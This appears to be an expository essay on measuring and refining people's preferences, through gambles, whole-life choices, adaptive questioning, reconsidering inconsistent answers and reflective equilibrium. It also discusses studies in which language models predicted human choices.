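Even a sincere and stable ranking doesn't show what the respondent took the words to mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read short statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave, and 49% of these people wanted it to be truthful. Among those who elaborated, some meant that it should cite sources, some that it should follow expert opinion, and some that it should report unpopular views. On a rating scale, all of them could have ticked the same box. People also attached conditions to their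 wishes. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", a condition they could not have expressed by choosing between two sample replies.

But somebody has to interpret the text. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of the statements into categories reached an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with one of them slightly better, at 0.55. The statements were also short, about 40 words on average, and probably covered whatever came to mind first, so the fact that nobody asked for forgiveness or self-respect is only weak evidence that nobody cares about them. For a single respondent, open questions seem most useful early on, to find out which considerations the other items should cover. The interviewer can then ask Fred whether a summary of his answer is right, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could not do with statements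 from an existing dataset.

### Gambles and lengths of time

Economists usually want to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and they often use gambles to find out. In a well-known list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, each row offers a choice between two lotteries. Lottery A pays \$2.00 or \$1.60, and lottery B pays \$3.85 or \$0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. On average, A pays more in the first four rows and B pays more after that. Someone who cares only about the average switches to B at row five, while someone who dislikes risk switches later. Across Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants were averse to risk.

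*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI assistant could show its user lists like this, with outcomes that matter for the task. In one example, a traveller chooses between a journey with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and another with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both journeys average 15.2 hours, so the choice depends on how the traveller feels about the uncertainty.

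Medical researchers use similar questions to put states of health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In a *time trade-off*, Fred imagines having a chronic illness and says how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with it. If he says eight, the illness gets a utility of 0.8. In a *standard gamble*, he imagines a treatment that cures him with probability $p$ and otherwise kills him, and says what value of $p$ would make him indifferent about taking it. If he says 0.9, the illness gets a utility of 0.9.

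Fred's two numbers can differ even if he answers carefully, because neither question isolates the quality of life with the illness. His answer to the gamble also reflects his fear of dying tomorrow, and his answer to the time trade-off also reflects how much he cares about distant years. A further problem with the gamble is that people are bad at reasoning about small probabilities.

### Choosing between whole lives

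Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided probabilities by having people choose between complete lives. They used 28 template stories, each a few paragraphs long. In one, Mia Cassopolis loses her mother at four, tours the American South in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. Each time a story appeared, the researchers set the age at death at random between 60 and 90 and raised or lowered the household income by up to a third. They also varied the year of death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Everything else stayed broadly the same, so they could estimate how much the varied details affected people's choices.

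In the spring of 2025, 3,050 Americans each read six pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. About four weeks later, 2,162 of them compared six more pairs, including one they had seen before. The final data contained 29,748 choices, and the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US adult population. Before publishing these results, they gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and told it to answer as an adult American. The model therefore could not have learned the human answers in training.

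Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. People who saw a pair twice repeated their choice 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, so it agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other.

Part of the explanation is that the model's answers were steadier. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow their true preference most of the time and otherwise answer at random. If the random share is 30%, both answers to a repeated pair reflect the true preference about 49% of the time, and the answers match by chance in half of the remaining 51%, which gives the observed 74%. After removing this noise, they estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly identified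 the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasoned first, though with a standard error of about 12 points.

We can use the same figures to estimate how much knowing the individual would help. Someone who knew only the majority's true preference on each question would match a person's answers about 71% of the time, while someone who knew that person's own true preferences would match 85%, with random answers accounting for the rest. GPT-5.4 is already close to 71%, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from learning about the particular person.

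The researchers tried to give the model such knowledge by telling it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, plus their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, money and long life. This changed many of the model's choices but hardly brought them closer to the respondent's. Agreement rose from 66% to 68% for direct answers and fell from 68% to 67% when the model reasoned first. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment suggests that a few of the person's own choices might have helped more than general descriptions, although this study didn't test that.

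The model's trade-offs were only roughly similar to people's. When answering directly, it valued a longer life 44% more than people did, relative to income, and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. Reasoning first improved its predictions of choices but moved these trade-offs further from people's, to 126% and 75% above the human values. The order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

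Whole-life stories let respondents weigh things together, much as they would in life, but each choice takes a couple of minutes and yields a single yes or no. Respondents made at most twelve choices each, far too few to estimate one person's trade-off between income and years of life, so all the valuations are averages across people. With only 28 templates, the researchers also couldn't tell whether someone who rejected Mia's life disliked the touring or the lack of children. Respondents had no chance to reconsider their answers.

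### From choices to numbers

To turn choices into utilities, we need an assumption about how often people choose the option they like less. The most common one is the logistic choice model. If options A and B have utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}.$$

When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. A gap of 1 in A's favour makes it 0.73, and a gap of 3 makes it 0.95. Under this model, people therefore often make mistakes when two options are almost equally good, but rarely when one is much better.

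Suppose option A is four days a week at 80% of full pay and option B is five days at full pay. Fred faces this choice in ten different presentations, with changes to the wording, the order and the background details, and he picks A in eight of them. Rearranging the formula gives the estimated gap:

$$u_A-u_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39.$$

The standard error is approximately $\sqrt{1/8+1/2} \approx 0.79$, where 8 and 2 are the numbers of times he chose each option. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.16 to 2.94. It includes zero, so Fred might be indifferent even though he chose one option eight times out of ten. A fair coin lands heads at least eight times in about one of every 18 sets of ten tosses.

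If Fred answered 40 presentations and chose A at the same rate, 32 times, the standard error would fall to 0.40 and the interval would run from 0.61 to 2.16, which excludes indifference. But four times as many answers would only halve the error, and halving it again would take 160 answers.

Even this is too optimistic, because the calculation treats every answer as a fresh draw and Fred's answers are not fully independent. He remembers what he said before and may want to be consistent. If he is tired or has just argued with his manager, that affects every answer he gives that day, and a wrong belief about his pension affects all of them. A standard correction shows how much this can matter. When any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ answers are worth only about

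$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, Fred's 40 answers are worth about eight. Spreading the questions over several weeks helps with mood and memory. It doesn't help with the pension, and over a long enough period his preferences may change.

The utilities have no natural unit. A gap of 1.39 means only that Fred chooses A about 80% of the time, so a careless person's gaps will be smaller than a careful person's even if they care just as much. The usual remedy is to compare the utilities with each other. Suppose that, across many job choices, the best fit for Fred gives 0.7 to each percentage point of pay and 15.4 to a free Friday. The Friday is then worth 22 points of pay, and he should accept the four-day week at anything above 78%. If he had answered more carelessly, both numbers might have been half as large and he would have picked A only about two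 times in three, but the Friday would still be worth 22 points. Abdel Haq and colleagues express their valuations relative to income for the same reason.

The results also depend on the error model. To separate noise from preference, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people answer at random a fixed share of the time, however strongly they prefer one option. With their figure of 30%, someone who slightly prefers A and someone who would do almost anything for A both choose it 85% of the time. Fred's eight out of ten would then be evidence that he prefers A, but not of how much. The logistic model seems more realistic for close choices, and the random-answer model for people who have stopped reading. Many respondents probably make both kinds of error.

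### Choosing the next question

If Fred had picked A all ten times, the formula would give an infinite gap, but we would know only that the gap is large, and repeating the question would add very little. Under the logistic model, we learn most about the gap from questions whose answers we are least able to predict. Adaptive questioning uses the answers so far to choose each new question on this basis.

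The simplest adaptive method is to keep halving the range. If Fred accepts the four-day week at 82% of his pay, we rule out any minimum above 82% and next try a lower figure. This is fast, but a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true value. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving every possible value a probability and never reducing it to zero. Suppose the lowest share of his pay that Fred would accept is equally likely to be 75%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and that he answers wrongly one time in ten. He says yes to 82%, and then no to 77%.

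| Lowest share Fred would accept | Before any question | After yes to 82% | After no to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 45% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 85% | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 90% | 25% | 5% | 8% |

Before each question, a computer calculates for every available item how likely each answer is, how each answer would change the table, and how much uncertainty would remain on average. It then picks the item that leaves the least uncertainty. It would not offer Fred 60% of his pay, since he would be expected to refuse under all four possibilities. If he said yes to 82% by mistake and his true figure is 90%, the 90% possibility still has some probability, and later answers consistent with it can raise that probability again.

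*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019) used a method of this kind called dynamically optimised sequential experimentation (DOSE), which estimates both what each person prefers and how consistently they choose. The study used a number $\lambda$ to describe how much more people mind losing money than they enjoy winning it. A person with $\lambda = 2$ minds losing \$10 as much as they would enjoy winning \$20. Participants chose between a sure amount and a lottery with even odds.

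In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, 52% had a $\lambda$ below 1, meaning that losses bothered them less than equal gains pleased them. Earlier laboratory studies had put this share between 13% and 30%. The new method doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the share was 10% when Chapman and colleagues ran almost the same study on 369 students. A later paper on the method, *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, reports that in simulations its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In the US survey, the method was also faster and gave estimates that were more stable over time.

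These gains depend on starting with a reasonable model of what people might want, since the computer selects the questions that are most informative under that model. Chapman and colleagues used only even odds, which kept the choices simple but meant they couldn't learn how people treat small probabilities. If the model of Fred's preferences included only pay and free time, the program would never select a question about his manager.

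Adaptive methods can also change the form of a question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) varies which options appear together and how many, to get more information from each answer without tiring the respondent. The results so far come from simulations and concern the preferences of groups.

Gwern has proposed a more ambitious version, in which a language model learns to interview people. Ordinary personality tests ask everyone the same questions, regardless of what is already known about them. Gwern would first train a model on a large collection of answers to psychological questionnaires, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. The model would learn to predict people's answers, and also to predict which code a set of answers belongs to. A question would count as informative if its answer made the model assign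 a much higher probability to the right code. A program could then search each person's existing answers for the order of questions that identified them fastest, and the model would train on these sequences as examples of good interviews.

That would still limit the interviewer to questions from existing tests. Gwern therefore suggests inventing perhaps 10,000 simulated people, having the model answer any question on their behalf, and searching those answers for good sequences as well. All this is a proposal without reported results. The simulated people are its weakest part, because an interviewer trained on them would learn the model's picture of how people differ. GPT-5.4's failure to use respondents' attitudes in the life-stories study suggests that this picture could be quite inaccurate.

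A question can also identify a person without showing what they want. If Fred is the only respondent who collects antique barometers, a question about hobbies would identify him but reveal almost nothing about how he weighs pay against free time. Scoring each question by how much it improves predictions of his choices between jobs would avoid this problem, but it would require data on people who had both answered the questions and made such choices.

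## Asking people to reconsider inconsistent answers

Suppose Fred accepts a four-day week at 80% of his pay, and ten questions later turns down "Fridays off in exchange for a 20% pay cut". A choice model would treat the inconsistency as noise and estimate his preference as somewhere in between. The questioners could instead show Fred both answers and ask what he thinks of them. Economists have tried this mostly with gambles, because the rules for consistent choice between gambles are exact and a computer can find every violation.

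### The procedure

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran it roughly as follows.

1. Collect first answers, putting the same underlying choice to the person in several forms.
2. Look for pairs of answers that conflict under one simple principle, for instance that two descriptions of the same gamble should get the same answer.
3. Show the person both answers and ask whether the situations are different enough for different choices to make sense.
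4. If the person thinks the answers should match, ask which to keep. They can change either one, swap both, or think again and leave both alone.
5. Ask for the reason, whatever they decide.
6. Put some pairs that already agree through the same questions, as a placebo. If people changed these just as often, their revisions would show only that they change an answer when somebody queries it.
7. Repeat, because fixing one conflict can create another.

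Circular preferences need a slightly different screen. If someone prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the program shows all three and invites the person to rank them. They can tick a box if they would rather not rank them.

### A test with retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about their annual spending after age 65. In one version, at age 35, a student could choose a guaranteed \$100,000 a year or invest. By age 50, the investment would have risen or fallen with equal probability, and the student would choose again. After a rise, the choice was between a guaranteed \$150,000 and an even chance of \$225,000 or \$108,000. After a fall, it was between a guaranteed \$72,000 and an even chance of \$108,000 or \$52,000.

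The students saw these choices in seven formats. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, the differences between one format and the next should not affect their choices. Economists usually state the theory with an axiom called independence, which is hard to understand without training, so the researchers split it into six principles that students could grasp at a glance. The table shows how many of the possible conflicts occurred among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later.

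| What changes from one question to the other | Conflicts in first answers | Conflicts after two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The screen also shows what could have happened but didn't, such as the rise when the investment has fallen | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| The student decides in advance what to do after a fall, instead of once it has happened | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| The student also makes the earlier decision whether to invest at all | 13.9% | 14.2% |
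| The student picks between complete plans instead of deciding step by step | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| The screen shows only the gamble that a plan amounts to, without its decisions | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Two even chances in a row become a single draw with 25% chances | 26.1% | 8.9% |

Across all six principles, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The rate was down to 11.0% by the end of the first session but back up to 15.1% when the students returned, so part of the improvement wore off within weeks. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%.

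When shown a conflicting pair, these students removed the conflict 46.0% of the time, but they changed placebo pairs only 1.9% of the time. When asked why they had revised, 46% said their first choice was a mistake, and 38% said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the principle. But the second reply is harder to interpret for anyone trying to measure an existing preference, because the student may have either discovered that preference or formed a new one. Among students who kept a conflict, 57% said the situations were different, and 25% said some of the options were equally good to them.

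The researchers also fitted a model in which each student has a fixed dislike of risk and any departure from it is random error. Between the first answers and the end of the second session, the variance of this error fell by about 70%, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, shrank by about 45%. The average dislike of risk showed no clear change. The drop in error is large, but its size depends on the model. If a student makes a choice for a good reason that the model leaves out, the effect of that reason counts as error, and a student who drops the reason just to give tidier answers appears to have become more accurate.

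Reconsidering did not bring students' choices closer to one of the principles. They went on choosing differently after a fall depending on whether they had also made the decision to invest. About as many became more cautious as became bolder. This does not fit the natural explanation that someone who has passed up a certain \$100,000 may see \$72,000 as a loss and gamble to win it back. Benjamin and colleagues formalised that idea, and their version predicts more risk-taking in such cases. Perhaps people have opposite feelings about passing up a certain amount, or perhaps this comparison was harder to follow than the others.

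The experiment rests on Benjamin and colleagues' premise that reconsidered choices are closer than first choices to what a person would choose with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. They take these ideal conditions from philosophers such as Railton and Smith. An hour in a laboratory doesn't meet them, so the researchers also have to assume that getting closer to the ideal conditions brings people's choices closer to their ideal preferences. They admit that this could be false, and compare the risk to a problem in economics, where correcting one of several faults can make the overall result worse. They say they have not validated the assumption.

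### Which principles people stand by

Earlier researchers had explained a principle to people and observed whether they accepted it, usually the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of independence. For example, you might choose between two options and then draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The safe option pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The risky one pays £5 million on tickets 1 to 10 and nothing on ticket 11. In one question, tickets 12 to 100 pay £1 million under both options, and in another they pay nothing under both. Many people choose the safe option in the first question and the risky one in the second. This violates the principle, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options and so can't be a reason to prefer either. The obvious defence is that drawing ticket 11 feels much worse when you have given up a certain £1 million.

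In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments for and against the principle. Their samples were small and the choices hypothetical, but people still violated the principle after reading the arguments. Benjamin and colleagues recount that people in one of the experiments found the argument against the principle more convincing, although most of them had followed the principle on one of the two problems. In a modern repetition with 147 people and real money, each person read the argument against the choice they had just made. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 switched to following it, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to violating it, leaving 61 violators. Evidently, arguments can lead people to revise their choices either towards the principle or away from it.

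In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students, a set of rules drawn with coloured circles, without presenting any arguments. For each rule, people said whether they wanted it to choose for them or would rather choose themselves. About 85% let a standard principle choose for them, while only about 10% did so for its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". They then chose between gambles for real money. Those who had picked a principle still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't picked it.

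Finally, people saw each case in which their choice of gamble had broken a rule they had chosen. They changed the gamble to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left both unchanged in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in those 47% of cases as mistakes by the person's own standards.

The average hides large differences between principles. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data, testing separately for each principle whether people revised their gambles to fit it more often than to fit its opposite. Unlike the original tests, theirs allowed for the fact that one person's answers are related to each other. Only two of the six principles passed. They then ran an experiment on one of those two, with 451 Americans online. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the principle, against 7% for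 its opposite, but they still left most of their violations uncorrected.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) thought the original design had made the principles look more appealing by placing them next to silly ones. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, they dropped the silly ones, called the rest "choice assistants", and let people revisit all their choices, including consistent ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the principle and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

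| Principle | An example of breaking it | More revisions than for its opposite? (Bayle and colleagues, reanalysis) | Share of classified violations that were intentional (Herweg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Preferring a four-day week to a pay rise, the rise to longer holidays, and longer holidays to the four-day week | Yes | 73% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Taking a 20% chance of \$10 over a 40% chance of \$6 when a third gamble is also on offer, but not when it isn't | Yes | Not tested |
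| Dominance | Taking a 38% chance of €9 over a 42% chance of €9, when the gambles are otherwise equally good | No clear difference | 45% |
| Independence | Preferring a certain \$16 to an even chance of \$30, but a 10% chance of \$30 to a 20% chance of \$16 | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Branch independence | Switching options when a prize common to both changes, as with tickets 12 to 100 | No clear difference | 91% |
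| Consistency | Choosing differently when the same two gambles come round again | No clear difference | 75% |

The two right-hand columns seem to disagree about transitivity, and much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a violation only if they had first picked the principle. When Herweg and colleagues also left out people who had rejected the principle at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%, and the shares for the other three principles fell by about 30 points.

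Including these people also has a drawback. In about 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person had never picked the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that declining a rule is hard to interpret in their own design, since someone may agree with the rule and still want to choose for themselves. So the 70% probably overstates deliberate rejection, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures probably understate it.

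"No clear difference" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these comparisons rely on the very few people who picked an opposite rule and then broke it. Only 5% picked the opposite of consistency.

### Rejecting a principle or failing to follow it

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people don't correct their violations of independence. People may understand the principle and reject it, as the older experiments suggest, or the principle may be so complicated that they can't see they have broken it, even when shown the evidence. Somebody extrapolating Fred's wishes should respect a considered rejection but might reasonably correct an oversight. It is hard to tell which has happened, because the person leaves their answers unchanged in both cases.

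Dominance shows how much can depend on the display. In one question Herweg and colleagues used, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100.

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, and the first gives a slightly better chance of €9, so the first dominates the second. But anyone who takes the first and draws a number above 80 gets nothing and knows that the other gamble would have paid €30. Across two questions of this kind, 52% of people chose the worse gamble at least once. When a separate group of 112 saw each gamble as a plain list of prizes and chances, nobody did. Fear of regret would explain this, because the plain list doesn't show what the two gambles would pay on the same draw, but so would the difficulty of adding up the chances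 in the first display.

A questioner can partly distinguish people who reject a principle from people who don't understand it by having them apply it to a new example before asking whether they accept it. If someone can't say what the principle would recommend in the new case, we can't tell from their refusal to revise their answers whether they reject it.

### Pressure to please the experimenter

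People who are shown their own contradiction may guess that the researcher wants them to resolve it. Placebo pairs guard against people who change whatever they are asked about, but not against people who want to look consistent. Such people would fix the conflicting pairs and leave the matching pairs alone, which fits the pattern of 46.0% against 1.9%.

Benjamin and colleagues found some faults of this kind in their own design. The screen joined a student's two inconsistent choices with "but", and they would now use "and". They had also given matching options the same letters in different formats, which hinted that the answers ought to match. When asked for their reasons, hardly any students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted (0.6% of those who revised and 2.6% of those who didn't), though people trying to please may not notice or admit it.

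Experiments that never tell people that their answers conflict provide better evidence that pressure isn't the only reason people become more consistent. In one by the economists Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, people answered the same 25 questions twice and could then revise some of their choices. A score for consistency with expected utility theory, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. This modest improvement may be close to the least one should expect from reflection alone.

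However, some revisions seem to come from a willingness to obey any rule one has signed up to. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online study of independence alone. According to Bayle and colleagues, people changed their gambles to fit the principle in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% too, even though the opposite is close to nonsense. Everyone in this comparison had picked the rule they were revising towards.

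Future studies could include a fake conflict by giving different options the same letters, or could invite people to change a reconsidered answer back to their first one. Neither would remove the difficulty Slovic and Tversky noticed, that people feel more pressure to accept a principle the more clearly researchers explain it.

### Changing the wrong answer

Even a sincere revision can make a person's answers less accurate. Suppose that a fully informed Fred would take the four-day week at 80% of his pay. His yes is then right, and the no that conflicts with it is wrong. Changing the no would make both answers right, but changing the yes would make them consistent and both wrong.

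Suppose a person gives two inconsistent answers, one right and one wrong, and resolves the conflict by changing one of them. If he corrects the wrong one with probability $q$, he has $2q$ right answers on average after revising. This is an improvement only if $q$ is more than one half. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which answer to change becomes far more consistent but, on average, no more accurate.

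Nobody can observe $q$ directly, but a second session gives a clue. If Fred faced the same conflict twice, some weeks apart, and resolved it independently each time, the chance of his arriving at the same answer would be

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

The chance that the two sessions agree is 50% for someone who tosses a coin and 68% for someone with $q=0.8$. It is also 68% for someone with $q=0.2$, who usually drops the right answer. Agreement between sessions can therefore rule out random tidying, but not a mistake the person makes every time. If the words "pay cut" frighten Fred whenever he reads them, he will settle on no in both sessions.

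Benjamin and colleagues compared students' answers across two sessions. First answers agreed 68.1% of the time and reconsidered answers 72.2%, while random choice would give about 49%. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The students evidently did not revise their answers at random. But the gain is small for a procedure that removed well over half of the conflicts, and more than a fifth of the reconsidered choices still differed between sessions even when the sums were the same. Much of the new consistency seems to have held only within a session.

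If one question format were known to be more trustworthy than the others, the questioner could count revisions towards its answers as corrections. Benjamin and colleagues looked for such a format and didn't find one. They were surprised that students didn't tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler formats. The researchers suggest checking whether people's later real-life choices match their reconsidered answers better than their first ones, but they had no such data.

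### Other signs of a mistake

Something other than inconsistency may show which answer is wrong. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice *improvable* if a helper would choose differently. The helper has the same information as the person, fully knows the person's aims and can perfectly work out the best option. In Fred's case, this helper would know that he wants the diamond but, unlike the earlier helper, wouldn't know which box it is in. The researchers compared three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical question, people chose between a guaranteed \$14 and a 50% chance of \$30.

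The most direct method is to check whether the person has understood the options. Bernheim and colleagues had people fill in a table of each gamble's chances and prizes, and 11% of these tables contained errors. People took the certain amount 75% of the time when their table was right and 67% when it was wrong, so misreading didn't explain their caution. Violations of independence, of the kind in the table of principles above, were also more common among people who had filled in their tables correctly. This counts against the idea that such violations come from misreading the gambles, although a person can understand both gambles and still not see the principle that connects them.

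The check also misses many mistakes. Some questions had an objectively right answer, and a substantial share of the wrong choices on these came from people who had described the options correctly.

Another method is to ask people how confident they are in their choices and to distrust the ones they feel unsure about. But people often felt unsure without suspecting a mistake. Some were unsure only because they didn't know how the gamble would turn out, and others because they liked the two options almost equally.

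The last method looks for the same behaviour in a task where it is certainly wrong. Bernheim and colleagues replaced the even chance of \$30 with a guaranteed payment of "0.5 × \$30". Anyone who still prefers \$14 is turning down \$15. If people appear as cautious here as they are with gambles, their caution with gambles might also be an error. The patterns matched at first, but largely because some people hadn't noticed that the second task involved no risk. Among those who had understood it, the apparent caution shrank sharply.

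The last two methods also contradicted each other. Caution over small sums counted as a mistake when judged by matching patterns, but the *lack* of caution did when judged by confidence. For a questionnaire, the check on understanding seems the most useful of the three, and it is best done before Fred sees any conflict between his answers. If he doesn't know what the offer would do to his take-home pay, he needs the figures first. If he has low confidence in an answer, it is better to ask him a further question than to discard the answer.

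### When the person keeps the conflict

Some people understand that their answers conflict and still leave them unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they would not rank three plans after giving circular preferences among them. In 46% of the replies, students said they didn't know which plan they preferred. In another 20% they said the circular preferences were how they really felt, in 15% that the plans were equally good, and in 14% that ranking them was too hard.

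The scheme that Herweg and colleagues used to sort their results is a good start for a record. It classifies them by whether the first answers broke the principle, whether the person accepts the principle in the end, and whether the final answers still break it. If Fred keeps both answers and rejects the principle, he has made an exception on purpose, but if he keeps them while accepting the principle, the matter is unresolved. A fuller record would also contain what a later reader needs to interpret the conflict.

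| Entry | Fred's case |
|---|---|
| The two answers, with exact wording, order and dates | Yes to "four days at 80% of full pay". Ten questions later, no to "Fridays off in exchange for a 20% pay cut". |
| The principle | Two descriptions of the same offer should get the same answer. |
| Whether he can apply it | Yes. He used it correctly on an example about holidays. |
| Whether he accepts it | Yes, in general. |
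| What he changed | Nothing. |
| His reason, in his own words | "A pay cut is something they do to you. Going part-time is something you choose." |
| The nearest standard reason | The situations are different. |
| When to ask again | In four weeks, with the two questions in the opposite order. |

How a model of Fred should handle the conflict depends on his reason for it. His reply suggests that he cares who initiates the change, which neither question mentioned. The two offers were therefore different to him, and the description of each should say whose idea the change was. If he said instead that he didn't mind either way, the model should record a tie. If he couldn't give a reason, it should keep both answers and a range for the lowest pay he would accept, perhaps 78% to 85%, until he has tried a few Fridays off.

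## Bringing principles and judgements into reflective equilibrium

In the experiments with gambles, researchers supplied the principles and people decided whether to follow them. Moral questions have no agreed list of principles, so the respondent has to supply the principles as well. The usual method is reflective equilibrium. A person states general principles that seem to explain their judgements about particular cases, looks for cases where the principles and judgements conflict, and revises either until they support each other.

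### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference, as Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). We change a rule of logic if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we reject an argument if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to give up. John Rawls later gave the method its name and used it to defend his theory of justice.

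Rawls wanted the process to start from *considered judgements*, which people make when nothing obvious is likely to distort them. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, list his conditions: the person wants to get the answer right, is calm and clear-headed, doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer, and is fairly confident of it. The condition about gain or loss would exclude almost everything Fred says about his own working week, so these conditions suit moral questions about other people better than preferences about one's own life.

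Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the conditions and let the later revisions deal with bad judgements, partly because a filter can remove useful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also weakly drawn to equality. A rule that admits only confident judgements would exclude the one that might have led this person to reconsider. A questionnaire can avoid this by keeping every judgement and recording how confident the person is in each.

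In *narrow* equilibrium, people look for principles that fit the judgements they already have, and change those judgements only slightly. In *wide* equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Their final views may be very different from their initial ones. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything this requires.

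Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose someone thinks the unemployed should get less help, and defends this with the principle that people should bear the consequences of their own choices and the theory that the unemployed chose not to work. If they believe the theory only because it fits their original judgement, the theory adds no support to that judgement.

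### The method as a questionnaire

Philosophers usually do all this in their heads or in print. A questionnaire could follow the same steps and keep a record.

1. Collect judgements about specific cases, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 10.
2. Ask for a principle that would explain them.
3. Work out what the principle implies for every case, and check that the person agrees with the working.
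4. Show each conflict between the principle and a judgement. Keep the original answers on screen, since in experiments on choice blindness some people defend answers they never gave.
5. Let the person change the judgement, change the principle or leave both alone, and record their reason.
6. Repeat until a whole round changes nothing.

For a wide equilibrium, the questioner would also present facts, rival principles and arguments before each round.

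Suppose Fred answers four questions about lying. He then offers the principle that a lie is acceptable if it spares the person pain, and wrong otherwise.

| The lie | Fred's first answer (confidence) | What his first principle implies | What his revised principle implies | Fred's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a mother with dementia, who keeps asking for her late husband, that he is at work | Acceptable (9) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
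| Telling a buyer that a car has never been in a crash | Wrong (10) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A doctor telling a patient that a fatal tumour is harmless | Wrong (8) | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
| Telling a friend that his bad business plan is good | Acceptable (4) | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first round, Fred's principle conflicts with his judgement about the doctor. He keeps the judgement, because the patient could use the truth to decide how to spend his last months. He therefore revises the principle so that a lie is acceptable if it spares the person pain and they have no use for the truth, and wrong otherwise. In the second round, the new principle conflicts with his answer about the friend. Fred changes that answer to "wrong", because he was never sure of it and the friend is about to invest his savings. A third round changes nothing, so the procedure ends.

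His sister Ruth gives the same four answers and the same first principle, but she is less sure about the doctor (5) and more sure about the friend (8). When she sees that the principle conflicts with her judgement about the doctor, she decides that the patient would be better off without months of fear. She keeps the principle and changes the judgement to "acceptable". She makes no changes in the next round.

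Both have reached equilibrium, and although they started with identical answers, they now disagree about two of the four cases. This was partly predictable from their confidence ratings, but anyone who had recorded only "acceptable" or "wrong" would have expected them to agree.

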